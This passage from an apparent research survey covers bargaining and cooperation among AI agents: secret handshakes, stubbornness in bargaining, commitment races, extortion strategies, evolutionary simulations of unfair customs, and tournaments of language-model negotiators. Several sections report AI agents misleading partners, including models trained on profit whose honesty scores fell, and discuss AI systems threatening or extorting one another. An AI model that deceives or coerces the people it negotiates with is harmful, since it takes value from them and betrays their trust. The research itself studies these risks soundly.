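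Other changes close the gap between 4 and 20. If only two rounds remain, cooperation is worth just 4, so no outlay on a signal can separate cooperators from exploiters. An outlay of 5 may burden a well-funded exploiter only as much as an outlay of 2 normally would. An exploiter that shows the same signal to five partners at once can collect 20 before any of them warns the others.

Identities that are easy to create do similar damage if an agent can reuse its proof of payment under a new name. An exploiter that pays 5 once and uses the proof under four names takes 16 in total and keeps 11 after the payment. Charging each new name separately solves this, but an honest agent that restarts under a new name must then pay again. No entry price stops an agent from cooperating for nine rounds and grabbing in the tenth, which earns 22 before the price, compared with 20 for cooperating throughout.

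### The secret handshake

A signal can start cooperation in a population of defectors even if sending it doesn't lower the sender's payoff, as long as none of the defectors fake it. Robson (1990), in *Efficiency in evolutionary games*, called this the secret handshake. A few newcomers send the signal, cooperate with anyone else who sends it, and defect against everyone else. In the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier, defectors earn 1 in every meeting. The newcomers also earn 1 against defectors but earn 2 with each other, so they spread.

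Then mimics arrive, which carry the mark but defect. A mimic earns 3 from a true handshaker, which gets 0, and 1 from another mimic. If a tenth of the marked agents are mimics, handshakers average 1.8 against marked partners and mimics average 2.8. Mimics lead by 1 point whatever the mix, so they take over and every agent earns 1 again. Robson concluded that in the one-shot dilemma the better outcome may appear for a while but cannot last.

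The handshake survives in games where mimics do worse than the agents they imitate. In the stag hunt, a mimic that hunts rabbits among stag hunters gets 8, while the stag hunters get 9 with each other. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, handshakers can play tit-for-tat with partners that give the handshake. Over enough rounds, a mimic then gets less from handshakers than they get from each other. Robson suggested that in the repeated game this process eventually makes cooperation inevitable.

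### The value of looking stubborn

An agent can also send the opposite signal, that it will never give way. Abreu and Gul (2000), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, worked out when this benefits the agent. In their model, two players divide one unit. Each is probably flexible but might be stubborn, and neither knows whether the other is. A stubborn player always demands the same share, accepts that share or more, and refuses anything less.

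1. Player 1 names a share. A flexible player can name the same share as a stubborn one and so pass for it.
2. Player 2 accepts or names a share of its own that clashes with the first.
3. If the demands clash, both wait. Either can end the dispute at any moment by accepting the other's demand. Meanwhile, the deal loses value to each player at that player's discount rate, r.

A compromise offer midway through bargaining does not help its sender, because it reveals that the sender is flexible. Abreu and Gul prove that, when both sides can make offers frequently, the first player to reveal flexibility concedes almost at once, regardless of the exact rules about who may make an offer when. This is the strongest theoretical argument against cooperative signals in bargaining.

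The speed at which flexible players give up follows from a balance of costs and gains. Suppose player i demands a_i and player j demands a_j. If j concedes now, it gets 1 − a_i. Waiting a short time dt costs j about r_j(1 − a_i)dt in lost value. If player i concedes at rate λ_i, the wait also gives j a chance λ_i dt of receiving a_j instead, which is a gain of a_i + a_j − 1. In equilibrium the cost equals the expected gain, so

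λ_i = r_j(1 − a_i)/(a_i + a_j − 1).

Only flexible players concede, so the longer a player holds out, the more likely it is to be stubborn. In equilibrium, this probability must reach 1 for both players at the same time. If it reached 1 for player 1 first, a flexible player 2 would concede at that moment, so player 1 would not have been willing to concede just before. For the times to match, the player whose reputation for stubbornness grows more slowly must concede at the start with some probability.

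Suppose both players demand 0.6 and a deal loses about 10 percent of its value per day. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2, or 0.2 per day. If each has a 1 percent chance of being stubborn, the dispute can last up to 23 days, although most end within the first few. A flexible player is always indifferent between waiting and conceding, so its expected payoff is the 0.4 it would get by conceding immediately, compared with 0.5 from an even split. Two flexible players together lose 0.2 to delay.

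Asking for less can strengthen a player's bargaining position. Suppose player 2 demands 0.5 instead, and is as likely to be stubborn as before. Its reputation for stubbornness now grows faster than player 1's, so player 1 has to concede immediately about 60 percent of the time, and player 2's expected share rises from 0.4 to 0.46. As stubborn types become rarer, the probability that player 1 concedes immediately approaches 100 percent. Abreu and Gul find that delay and waste disappear in this limit if players can choose among many possible demands.

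Patience also strengthens a player's bargaining position. If both players demand 0.6 but a deal loses value twice as fast for player 2, player 2 concedes at the start 90 percent of the time. In the limit with many possible demands, the more patient player gets two thirds. On the cluster, this would favour Rosa's agent over Nadia's, whereas a convention based on need would favour Nadia's.

The waste in these examples comes from doubt about whether the other side will concede. If a flexible partner knows that an agent will never take less than 0.6, it gains nothing by waiting and accepts 0.4 at once. The stubborn agent gets more than an even split, and the pair loses nothing. The same holds for a demand of 0.9, unless the partner can get more elsewhere. A partner that could get 0.3 elsewhere, for example, would refuse any demand above 0.7.

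Two agents that are both known to be stubborn never reach a deal. Suppose a fraction s of agents openly hold out for 0.6 of the resource, while flexible agents accept the remainder from them and split evenly with each other. Stubborn agents average 0.6(1 − s) and flexible agents average 0.5 − 0.1s, so stubbornness earns more only while fewer than 20 percent of agents are stubborn. With a demand of 0.9, that threshold rises to 80 percent. If agents kept copying whichever policy earned more, the stubborn share would reach 80 percent, 64 percent of negotiations would end in impasse, and everybody would average 0.18.

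Abreu and Gul's model covers a single negotiation. When the same agents meet again, an agent that gives in also shows that it is flexible before later rounds, which probably gives each side more reason to hold out.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Embrey, Frechette and Lehrer (2015) had human subjects play the model of the same name in a laboratory. The researchers built stubborn types with fixed demands into the game. Subjects chose their opening demands and, when these clashed, how long to hold out. Many imitated the stubborn types, as the theory predicts, while some opened with demands low enough to be compatible with the stubborn types' demands. But subjects made aggressive demands more often and held out longer than the theory predicts, so they lost more to delay than they would have in equilibrium.

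Embrey and colleagues think the model is most useful when people understand why some bargainers never concede. An AI agent whose user has set a fixed minimum may fit that description better than most human negotiators.

### Races to commit first

If a reputation for stubbornness helps an agent in bargaining, the agent has a reason to commit before its partner does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that a race to commit first could end in disaster among advanced AI systems. His argument concerns agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will threaten a partner that is likely to give in, and will give in to a threat it believes unless it is worried about its reputation. It therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, and so before it has thought the matter through.

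Two agents can make conflicting commitments without knowing about each other's. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AI systems each resolve to punish bullying but use different formulas for a fair share. Each treats the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they go to war. He thinks software is more exposed to this problem than people are, because a code change can bind an agent more firmly than any human vow and may be easier for others to verify. He describes his claims as weakly held.

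If two uncommitted agents would share, then committing and staying uncommitted have the same payoffs as insisting and yielding in Hawk–Dove. An agent therefore does better by committing as long as its partner is less than 40 percent likely to have committed already. The agents face the same contest as before, but at the earlier stage when they choose whether to commit.

One objection is that a sensible agent need not reward a commitment. Suppose two agents divide $10, and one announces that it will take $6 or leave both with nothing. If the other accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, the first gets slightly less on average than the $5 it would get from an even split, so it doesn't gain by making the demand.

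This policy works only on agents that take it into account. Against an agent that has already committed to its demand, the responder expects about $3.33 instead of the $4 it would get by giving in. The two agents may also disagree about what is fair, and if each sincerely thinks its own fair share is $6, each will resist the other's honest demand as if it were extortion.

The philosopher Derek Parfit described the extreme case in 1984. A man with a bomb enslaves the only other person on an island by threatening to blow it up. The victim becomes someone who ignores threats, and the man can see the change, so the victim goes free. Then the man forgets this for a moment and repeats his threat, the victim ignores it, and both die.

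Another objection is that a commitment has no effect on a partner that cannot see it. In Chicken, throwing out the steering wheel does not help against a blindfolded driver. But that driver has to guess, and if both drivers guess that the other will swerve, they crash. More hopefully, people and institutions have long experience of resisting extortion. AI systems may learn from them how to resist it, and the more agents that can, the less an agent gains by making an early threat.

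### Commitments that limit the damage

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes a race in which two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. Verifying what the other has done takes time, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. Each AI could include an escape clause that drops its demand if the other's turns out to be incompatible, but it may leave the clause out for fear that the other will exploit it by demanding more.

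Commitments can also help agents cooperate, if the agents can check them. An agent might run a program that cooperates only with partners running the same program. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two such agents earn 2 each even if they meet only once, because if one switched to another program, its partner would defect and it would get at most 1. In bargaining, though, agents that favour different splits would choose different programs, and the dispute would continue.

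A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the way agents bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. It does not require the agents to agree on a split. For example, two countries about to fight over a territory might instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of winning it as the war would. In Hawk–Dove, two agents that both insist on taking the resource could toss a coin for it, and each would average 2 instead of −3.

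Making conflict less damaging can tempt agents to demand more. Suppose two agents agree that, if their demands total more than 100 percent, each will get what the other's demand leaves, and the rest will go to waste. If both demand 60 percent, each gets 40 percent instead of nothing. But an agent facing a demand for 60 percent now loses nothing by demanding 60 percent too instead of accepting 40, and if both raise their demands to 90 percent, each gets only 10 percent.

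The Center on Long-Term Risk therefore expects agents to join such a scheme only if joining does not encourage higher demands, and it lists the exact condition as an open problem. It cites DiGiovanni and colleagues, who found conditions in 2024 under which each agent would choose for itself a scheme that leaves nobody worse off than full concession would. Some of their assumptions, about what the agents believe about each other, may not hold in practice.

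A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. Suppose Viktor's agent might threaten to cancel Omar's jobs. Omar's agent could set up a dummy job and commit to responding to threats against the dummy exactly as it would to threats against the real jobs. If Viktor's agent finds the dummy slightly easier to cancel, it will threaten that instead. Omar's agent is no more likely to give in than before, and if Viktor's agent carries out the threat, nobody loses any useful work.

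Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. Developers could also rule them out by accident, for example by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval even when it can no longer reach a human. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, current models mostly reason poorly about safe Pareto improvements, even when researchers give them substantial background.

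## Simulations of evolving and learning agents

Researchers have used simulations to find out which of the many stable arrangements a group of agents will reach. In these simulations, programs play each other many times. The programs may keep fixed strategies, copy the strategy that earned the most, or learn from their own results.

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs to play it repeatedly. An MIT competition later borrowed this format for AI negotiators. Axelrod's fourteen entries, plus a program that chose at random, each played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself. In each round, both programs got 3 points if they cooperated and 1 if they defected. If only one defected, it got 5 and the other got 0. Two programs that always cooperated would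 therefore score 600 each.

Tit-for-tat won, with an average of 504 points per match. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) reprints the full table of scores. The top eight entries were all "nice", Axelrod's term for programs that are never the first to defect. They averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best other entry averaged 401. The nice entries did well mainly because they earned about 600 points in matches against each other.

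Axelrod ranked the entries by total points. Ranking them by matches won would have put tit-for-tat last, because it defects only after its partner has and so can never outscore its partner in a match. The entry that outscored the most opponents beat 12 of them but came eleventh on points. Another entry, Joss, mostly copied its partner but sometimes defected unprovoked. It beat tit-for-tat by 230 points to 225, but if it had always cooperated, it would have scored 600.

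The order among the eight nice entries depended largely on their matches with two other entries, which Axelrod called kingmakers. Tit-for-tat scored 597 against each of them, while the nice entry in seventh place scored 307 and 207. Rapoport and colleagues reran the tournament on paper in a different format, with three groups of five each sending a winner to a final. Across all possible groupings, tit-for-tat won only 11 percent of the time. Two other nice entries won 30 and 25 percent of the time, and the eight nice entries together won 99.7 percent.

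The label "nice" doesn't quite fit those two programs. Each beat tit-for-tat by 600 to 595, the score that results when a program cooperates for 198 rounds and defects in the last two (594 + 5 + 1, against 594 + 0 + 1). Cooperating to the end would also have earned them 600 points, so their lead came entirely from lowering tit-for-tat's score. In a final among cooperative programs, such a small lead can be enough to win.

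Axelrod then published his results and held a second tournament with 63 programs, which were no longer given the length of a match. Tit-for-tat won again. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the original Fortran code running and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63 percent of the repeats, and an entry by Otto Borufsen won about 31 percent. Borufsen's entry plays much like tit-for-tat but has ways to escape from cycles of retaliation. Every 25 moves it also checks whether its partner looks random or hostile, and if so, it starts defecting.

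Knight and colleagues conclude that the original field of strategies suited tit-for-tat unusually well. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) reports an earlier tournament of 176 strategies in which tit-for-tat never won in 50,000 repeats. The case for tit-for-tat in particular is therefore weak, but there is a stronger case for cooperating first and retaliating when necessary, since all of the top 15 entries in the reconstructed second tournament cooperated in at least 80 percent of their moves.

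Tit-for-tat outscores constant defection only when enough partners retaliate. Over 200 rounds, a program that always defects scores 1,000 against one that always cooperates, but only 204 against tit-for-tat. A tit-for-tat player would score 600 against either. If the partners are a mix of these two types, constant defection earns more than tit-for-tat once about half of them always cooperate.

### Extortion

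An aggressor can earn more than it would by always defecting if it leaves its partner a reason to keep cooperating. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered a family of strategies that do this. *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* explains that these strategies depend only on the previous round, yet enforce a linear relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does.

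An extortionate strategy fixes how the players share any gain over mutual defection. With Axelrod's payoffs and an extortion factor of 3, the rule is

extortioner's average − 1 = 3 × (partner's average − 1).

One strategy that enforces this rule bases the extortioner's probability of cooperating on the previous round. The probability is 11/13 if both cooperated, 1/2 if the extortioner cooperated and its partner defected, 7/26 if the extortioner defected and its partner cooperated, and 0 if both defected.

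Against a partner that always cooperates, the extortioner ends up cooperating in 7 rounds out of 11. The partner averages 21/11, or about 1.9 points a round, and the extortioner averages 41/11, or about 3.7. The partner would get only 1 by always defecting, and full cooperation is its best reply. The extortioner therefore earns more than its partner and more than the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation, although the pair's total falls from 6 to about 5.6.

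The scheme fails against a partner whose strategy prevents unequal payoffs. Over a long match, tit-for-tat always averages nearly the same payoff as its partner, and the rule above allows equal averages only at 1 point each. Two extortioners also hold each other to 1 point, because each enforces a gain three times the other's.

Extortion does badly in evolving populations. In a group of extortioners and tit-for-tat players, an extortioner earns about 1 from everybody, while tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other, so extortion dies out when players copy the best earners. If the rest of the group always cooperates instead, extortioners spread at first, but as they spread they meet each other more often. Their advantage disappears when they make up 4/9 of the group, at which point everybody averages about 2.5.

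An extortioner that can learn also has a reason to demand less. *The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks* notes that extortion with a factor of 1 can be viewed as tit-for-tat. An extortioner facing tit-for-tat could therefore raise its average payoff from 1 to 3 by giving up the extra share. *Outlearning extortioners* (2023) argues more generally that unbending strategies can foster fairness and cooperation.

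*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports an exception from experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the game was long enough and people knew they faced a computer, the extortionate programs earned more than the generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged above the payoff from mutual cooperation. People may see little point in punishing a program that cannot learn from it. Extortion is also harder to discipline when players earn a bonus for being more competitive, according to *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*.

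Extortion is self-defeating in a mixed population because extortioners meet each other. An agent that only sells and only meets buyers is another exception, because it avoids this problem however many other sellers use the same strategy.

### How a division becomes a custom

Aggression is more likely to become a custom in the Nash demand game, where the best reply to a large demand is a small one. Axtell and colleagues simulated how that happens. In each period, the simulation pairs agents at random, on average once per agent, and each pair divides 100 points by demanding 30, 50 or 70. An agent remembers what its last m opponents demanded and assumes that the next one will choose from the same mix. It then makes the demand with the highest expected payoff, but with a small probability it picks one at random instead.

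If an agent remembers only opponents that demanded 30 or 50, demanding 70 has a higher expected return than demanding 50 only when more than 5/7 of them demanded 30 (70 × 5/7 = 50). This is the threshold of two and a half to one given earlier. An agent that remembers ten opponents would need at least eight of them to have demanded 30, which makes a fair custom hard to dislodge.

If an agent remembers only opponents that demanded 30 or 70, demanding 50 succeeds exactly as often as demanding 70 but earns less, so the agent never compromises at 50. It demands 70 if more than 3/7 of the opponents it remembers demanded 30, and 30 otherwise.

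Both patterns appeared in the simulations. In one run with 100 agents and a memory of ten, nearly every agent expected an even split after 80 periods. In another, which started from a different mix of memories, the population was in what Axtell and colleagues call a fractious state after 150 periods. Agents switched between demanding 70 and settling for 30. Often two large demands exceeded the total, or two small ones left points unclaimed, and the average share was about 25 instead of 50.

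The fair norm is the more stable of the two in the very long run, but agents can take a very long time to reach it. In that simulation, the fractious state lasted more than a billion periods. Even with only ten agents and a memory of 13, escape took over 100,000 periods on average, and the time grew exponentially with both memory length and population size. A longer memory helps agents punish cheats, but in this model it also makes a bad custom harder to leave.

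Axtell and colleagues remark that people do not have time for a million interactions each, but software agents might. Agents that bargained once a second would complete a million rounds in under 12 days, although a billion would take more than 30 years.

Outcomes in the model become less fair when agents carry a visible label. Axtell and colleagues split the population into 50 "dark" and 50 "light" agents with identical abilities, and let each agent keep separate memories of the two groups. In one run, after 225 periods, agents split evenly within their own group, but when the groups met, dark agents demanded 70 and light agents demanded 30. In another run, the light agents were also stuck in a fractious state among themselves.

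Of the results so far, this one is the best for the aggressive agents. A dark agent gets 70 to its light partner's 30, more than the 50 it would get under a fair norm, and the pair wastes nothing. No light agent gains by resisting alone, since demanding 50 against a demand of 70 earns nothing. The dark agents did not need threats or a reputation for stubbornness. Chance encounters gave both groups matching expectations, and the agents' best replies to those expectations produced the unequal split. For AI agents, the label could be the name of the model or of the company that runs it.

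Whether such classes arise by chance is disputed. In *Persistence of discrimination*, Weisbuch (2018) rebuilt the model with a different learning rule. His agents keep a running average of what each demand has earned them, and they experiment less when one demand has clearly done better than the others. The class norm was again stable, and in this version it lasts indefinitely. But it appeared only when one group started with a bias towards large demands, never from random, unbiased starting conditions.

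Weisbuch also found no state in which agents kept switching between demands of 30 and 70, and he suspects that the original model's constant error rate produced the switching seen there. His populations could still divide into agents that habitually demanded 70 and others that habitually demanded 30, with much the same collisions. In his *Lattice Dynamics of Inequity* (2018), agents bargained with their neighbours, and disorder, fairness and inequity could each be stable, depending on the settings and the starting point.

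In lecture slides on the evolution of unfairness, O'Connor (2025) instead describes the original finding as robust. She explains that a label breaks the symmetry between agents. Unlabelled agents cannot tell which of them a rule such as "one side gets 70" favours, but agents labelled by colour can apply a rule such as "blues get more".

In both models, an unequal custom survives once it exists, but only Weisbuch's model requires an initial bias for one to form. This difference may not matter much for AI agents, because different companies' agents are unlikely to start with identical habits and so would easily meet Weisbuch's condition.

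### Separately trained agents with different ideas of fairness

The agents in those models learn from each other while they interact, but companies are more likely to train their agents separately and let them meet afterwards. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) tested this second case in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They used reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it a reward.

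Their simplest bargaining game gives two agents a choice between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert:

| Repeated concert game | Second agent picks Bach | Second agent picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both agents want to meet, and either concert is a defensible choice. Bach gives the highest total, 5 points compared with 4 for Stravinsky, but Stravinsky gives the worse-off agent 2 points instead of 1. A shared coin toss would give them averages of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of their payoffs, a third respectable standard of fairness. In a symmetric version with payoffs of 3, 2 and 2, 3, the coin toss would be best by every impartial standard. Here the standards conflict, and the folk theorem does not help choose among them.

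The other games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and two games on a grid. In the Coin Game, a red agent and a blue agent each earn 1 point for any coin they pick up, but lose 2 points when the other agent picks up a coin of their colour. In the bargaining version, the agents can collect some coins only by stepping on them together, and these joint coins benefit one agent more than the other. Each agent can collect other coins of its own colour alone. The combined score is highest when the agents always collect the joint coins, but the division is more equal when the disadvantaged agent takes some coins for itself.

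Stastny and colleagues used two learning algorithms known to produce cooperation. One accounts for how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns. The other, an elaborate form of tit-for-tat, learns both a cooperative way of playing that maximises a chosen measure of fairness and a way to punish partners that deviate from it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, agents from separate training runs generally cooperated when they met. In the two bargaining games, they did somewhat worse than agents trained together, even when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed.

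The agents failed in two ways. In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents did not count a disagreement over which concert to attend as defection, so they did not respond to it and kept going to different concerts. In the bargaining Coin Game, an agent punished its partner for apparent cheating when the partner was following a different standard of fairness it had learned, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

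The remedy that Stastny and colleagues tested is a norm-adaptive policy, which can follow more than one standard. Their agent starts with one standard from a list. If its partner seems to be following another standard on the list, the agent picks again at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. The table gives results for the bargaining Coin Game, on a scale where 0 means that cooperation failed completely and 1 is the best possible result by one of the two standards:

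| First agent's standard | Second agent: highest total | Second agent: more equal | Second agent: either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| More equal | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

One mismatch scored only 0.12, while the reverse mismatch scored 0.92, probably because the two roles are unequal. If the disadvantaged agent insists on equality, it takes coins that its partner thinks it should leave, and gets punished. When the advantaged agent favours equality instead, it is willing to concede more than its partner asks for, so the two have no conflict. Flexibility raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 when the second agent was flexible and to 0.91 when the first was.

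Flexibility can reduce an agent's share, because an agent that accepts either standard will end up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one. In the concert game, a first agent that is open to both concerts gets 2 a round with a partner that insists on Stravinsky, when it might have had 4. Since 2 is still better than the 0 it would get by refusing, the partner has the same advantage as a known stubborn bargainer.

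Stastny and colleagues prove that better design cannot remove this trade-off. Suppose each agent follows a policy that is part of an equilibrium, so that its partner cannot gain by departing from the arrangement. If the first agent's arrangement is Bach and the second's is Stravinsky, each can earn at most what it would get under the other's arrangement. The first agent then earns at most 2 and the second at most 1, for a total of 3, while either concert would have given them at least 4 together. An agent that does better than this against partners with other standards is open to exploitation by some of them.

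The experiments also made the problem easier than it would be in practice. The agents knew each other's payoffs, chose between two standards the researchers supplied, and followed a fixed procedure for switching between them. A real agent could misstate its payoffs to make its preferred division look fair.

### Language models trained to bargain for profit

Those agents trained towards some idea of a good joint outcome, but a company that sells a negotiating agent might train it only on the money it makes. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained a language model this way. A buyer and a seller haggled over cheap goods such as a kilogram of rice. The buyer had a private maximum price and the seller a private minimum. The buyer's maximum was always higher than the seller's minimum, so a deal could benefit both. In each round, both sent a message and a price at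 the same time. If the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's, they traded at the midpoint. If they reached no deal by the last round, both got nothing.

The researchers varied who knew the other side's limit, and first tested five models without extra training. The models reached a deal in at least 97.5 percent of negotiations, but the better-informed side did worse, contrary to theory. When a seller running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew the buyer's limit but the buyer did not know the seller's, the buyer took 70 percent of the available gain. The uninformed side tended to open with an ambitious offer, and the informed side moved towards it. The informed agents in these one-sided conditions often misled their partners but gained little from it. Another language model, GPT-5.2, gave them average honesty scores between 1.0 and 1.3 on a scale from 0 to 4.

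Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning. They rewarded it for its own share of the available gain, not for deception. When they trained only the buyer, prices in completed deals fell by about 45 percent of the available gain in the condition used for training, and the buyer's honesty score fell by about 0.35. When they trained only the seller, prices rose by 35 or 47 percent of the available gain and the seller's honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72, depending on the training method.

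Higher prices did not always leave the seller with more money. The changes below are fractions of the available gain, relative to the untrained model:

| Seller trained, buyer untrained | Method | Change in seller's payoff | Change in buyer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the seller knows the other's limit (as in training) | GRPO | +0.31 | −0.51 |
| Only the seller knows the other's limit (as in training) | CISPO | +0.18 | −0.66 |
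| Neither knows the other's limit | GRPO | −0.10 | −0.47 |
| Neither knows the other's limit | CISPO | −0.28 | −0.51 |

In the condition it had trained for, where it could see the buyer's limit, the seller earned more than the untrained model, even though it closed fewer deals. With the second method, the average price was slightly above the buyer's limit, so a typical buyer lost money by trading. When the seller could not see the limit, it earned less than the untrained model. Its prices in completed deals still rose, but more deals fell through.

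Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained one model to play both roles against itself. The seller became the more aggressive side and the pair closed fewer deals, even though each side faced an equally trained opponent. With the second method, when only the buyer knew the seller's limit, the seller gained 0.15 and the buyer lost 0.22, and the share of the available gain they realised fell from 90 to 83 percent. The largest drop in that share, 14 percentage points, came when the jointly trained model sold to an untrained buyer.

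The aggression showed mostly in the prices the agents offered. In one negotiation over a bag of salt, the buyer's limit was $6.17 and the seller's was $4.52. Before training, the seller opened at $5.50 and they traded at $5.84. After joint training, the seller wrote an equally bland message about a fair price but opened at $7.00, and they traded at $6.50. The judge's rating of the seller's honesty fell from 2 to 0. Some of the measured loss of honesty may therefore reflect harder offers sent with similar messages rather than new lies. Either would have much the same effect on a partner that reads the message as a cooperative signal.

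These agents had no memory of earlier negotiations. A buyer that had overpaid could not avoid that seller in future or warn other buyers, and the seller's reward did not depend on future business. The experiment therefore shows the effects of training on profit in one-off negotiations. Lost deals and overcharged buyers would probably matter more with repeat customers.

### From simulated populations to deployed agents

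O'Connor points out that evolutionary models of human morality can explain why a behaviour spreads, but not what inside the individual produces it. The same applies to software. One language model might yield because it works out that it would lose more by fighting than it could win, and another because its developers trained it to be agreeable. A simulation treats the two alike, but if the penalty for fighting fell, the first would stop yielding and the second might not.

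Models are better for testing plausible-sounding explanations, and O'Connor credits them with refuting several. The class norm, for instance, shows that an agent can keep 70 percent without being stronger, cleverer or more ruthless than its partner.

Simulations cannot establish what mix of partners a deployed agent will meet, and nearly every threshold in this section depends on that mix. They also usually model behaviour as changing in a few agents at a time, through random errors or gradual copying, whereas a company can change all of its agents at once.

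Suppose everybody in the model of Axtell and colleagues demands 50, and then a company that runs half of the agents releases an update that makes them always demand 70. The other agents soon remember as many demands for 70 as for 50. Demanding 50 now gets them 25 on average, so they switch to 30. For a while the updated agents average 35, which is more than their partners get but less than the 50 they got before. Then some of the agents that switched to 30 discover that demanding 70 gets them more, so they switch again. This continues until four in seven agents demand 70 and everyone, including the company's agents, averages 30. An agent that went back to demanding 50 on its own would average about 21.

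## Tournaments of AI negotiators

Axelrod's tournaments used short programs with only two possible moves. In February 2025, researchers at MIT and Johns Hopkins University held a similar contest for AI agents that haggle in ordinary language. Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues describe it in *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published the final version in 2026.

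### The MIT competition

The 278 participants came from more than 40 countries. Many were experienced negotiators, and about a fifth had no background in computer science. Each participant wrote a prompt telling an agent how to behave. Every agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, so differences between agents came mainly from the prompts. The organisers also told the model to pretend it had never learned anything about negotiation and to follow only the participant's advice.

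After a preliminary round about the price of a used table, 197 agents entered the final. Each met every other agent in both roles in three scenarios: the sale of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The two rounds totalled 180,098 negotiations. The chair sale was only about price, so one side's gain was the other's loss. The contracts covered several issues that mattered more to one side than to the other, so agents could create value by trading concessions. If the two sides reached no deal, each scored nothing in the chair sale and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in a contract.

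The researchers had another model, GPT-4.5, rate the style of each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant being friendly and showing empathy. Dominance meant being firm and advocating one's own interests, for example by opening with an ambitious offer, but it did not include breaking promises or taking without asking. A prompt could score high on both. One of the researchers also rated a fifth of the prompts, and those ratings agreed well with GPT-4.5's.

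Warmer agents reached more deals in both kinds of negotiation. When Vaccaro and colleagues counted every negotiation, including those that failed, warmer agents also claimed more value in the price negotiations and earned more points in the contracts. But in completed deals alone, warmer agents earned fewer points in the contracts, so their advantage came from avoiding impasses.

More dominant agents did better in the deals they completed, in both kinds of negotiation, but they also reached an impasse more often. Overall, they still claimed more in the price negotiations but had no significant advantage in the contract negotiations. Warmth and dominance both helped in a simple sale, and the researchers found no sign that either changed the effect of the other.

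### The chance of a deal and the size of the share

If an impasse is worth nothing, the two effects combine to give an agent's expected gain, which is the chance of a deal multiplied by what the agent gets from one. In the contracts, the gain would be whatever the agent earned above 500 points. The invented numbers below describe a sale in which a deal creates $100 of value for the two sides to divide.

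| Invented example | Chance of a deal | Agent's share of a deal | Agent's expected gain | Partner's expected gain | Pair's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm agent | 80% | $45 | $36 | $44 | $80 |
| Dominant agent | 65% | $60 | $39 | $26 | $65 |

The dominant agent earns more than its partner and $3 more than the warm agent, but the pair loses $15. If its chance of a deal fell below 60 percent, it would earn less than the warm agent.

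MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent in the competition called "The Art of the Deal", whose author told it to use ruthless tactics and care only about winning. Other agents walked away from it so often that it struggled to claim value.

Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", combined warmth with firmness. It was prompted to build rapport above all else, as a therapist would, and then to use what it had learned by listening to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well at reaching deals, claiming and creating value, and leaving a good impression. Its friendly messages promised no concessions, so they were cheap talk, much like the bland messages of the sellers that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained.

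In Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however badly the other behaves. An agent that depends on one shared cluster could be in that position.

The results are correlations. Warmth was not assigned at random, and people who wrote warm prompts may have written better prompts in other ways. The overall winner, NegoMate, relied on preparation, working through its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation. The 157 participants who entered both rounds moved in the opposite direction from the headline finding, writing less warm and more dominant prompts after the first round's results came out. That round was a price negotiation, in which more dominant prompts did do better.

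### Opening high and then giving way

Researchers at Yale and Tsinghua universities found no conflict between claiming more and closing more deals in a tournament of five language models. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) had the models haggle over 600 products from Craigslist and Amazon listings. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, for a total of 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds each. Each side had a private price limit, and 400 of the products had a price that would benefit both sides.

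The table shows results for those 400 products. The last column multiplies the first two, as in the formula above.

| Model and role | Share of the available gain in a deal | Deal rate | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 as seller | 77.0% | 95.6% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as seller | 72.6% | 91.7% | 66.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as seller | 57.6% | 94.9% | 54.7% |
| o3 as buyer | 47.2% | 98.0% | 46.3% |
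| Gemini 2.5 Flash as buyer | 24.3% | 86.4% | 21.0% |

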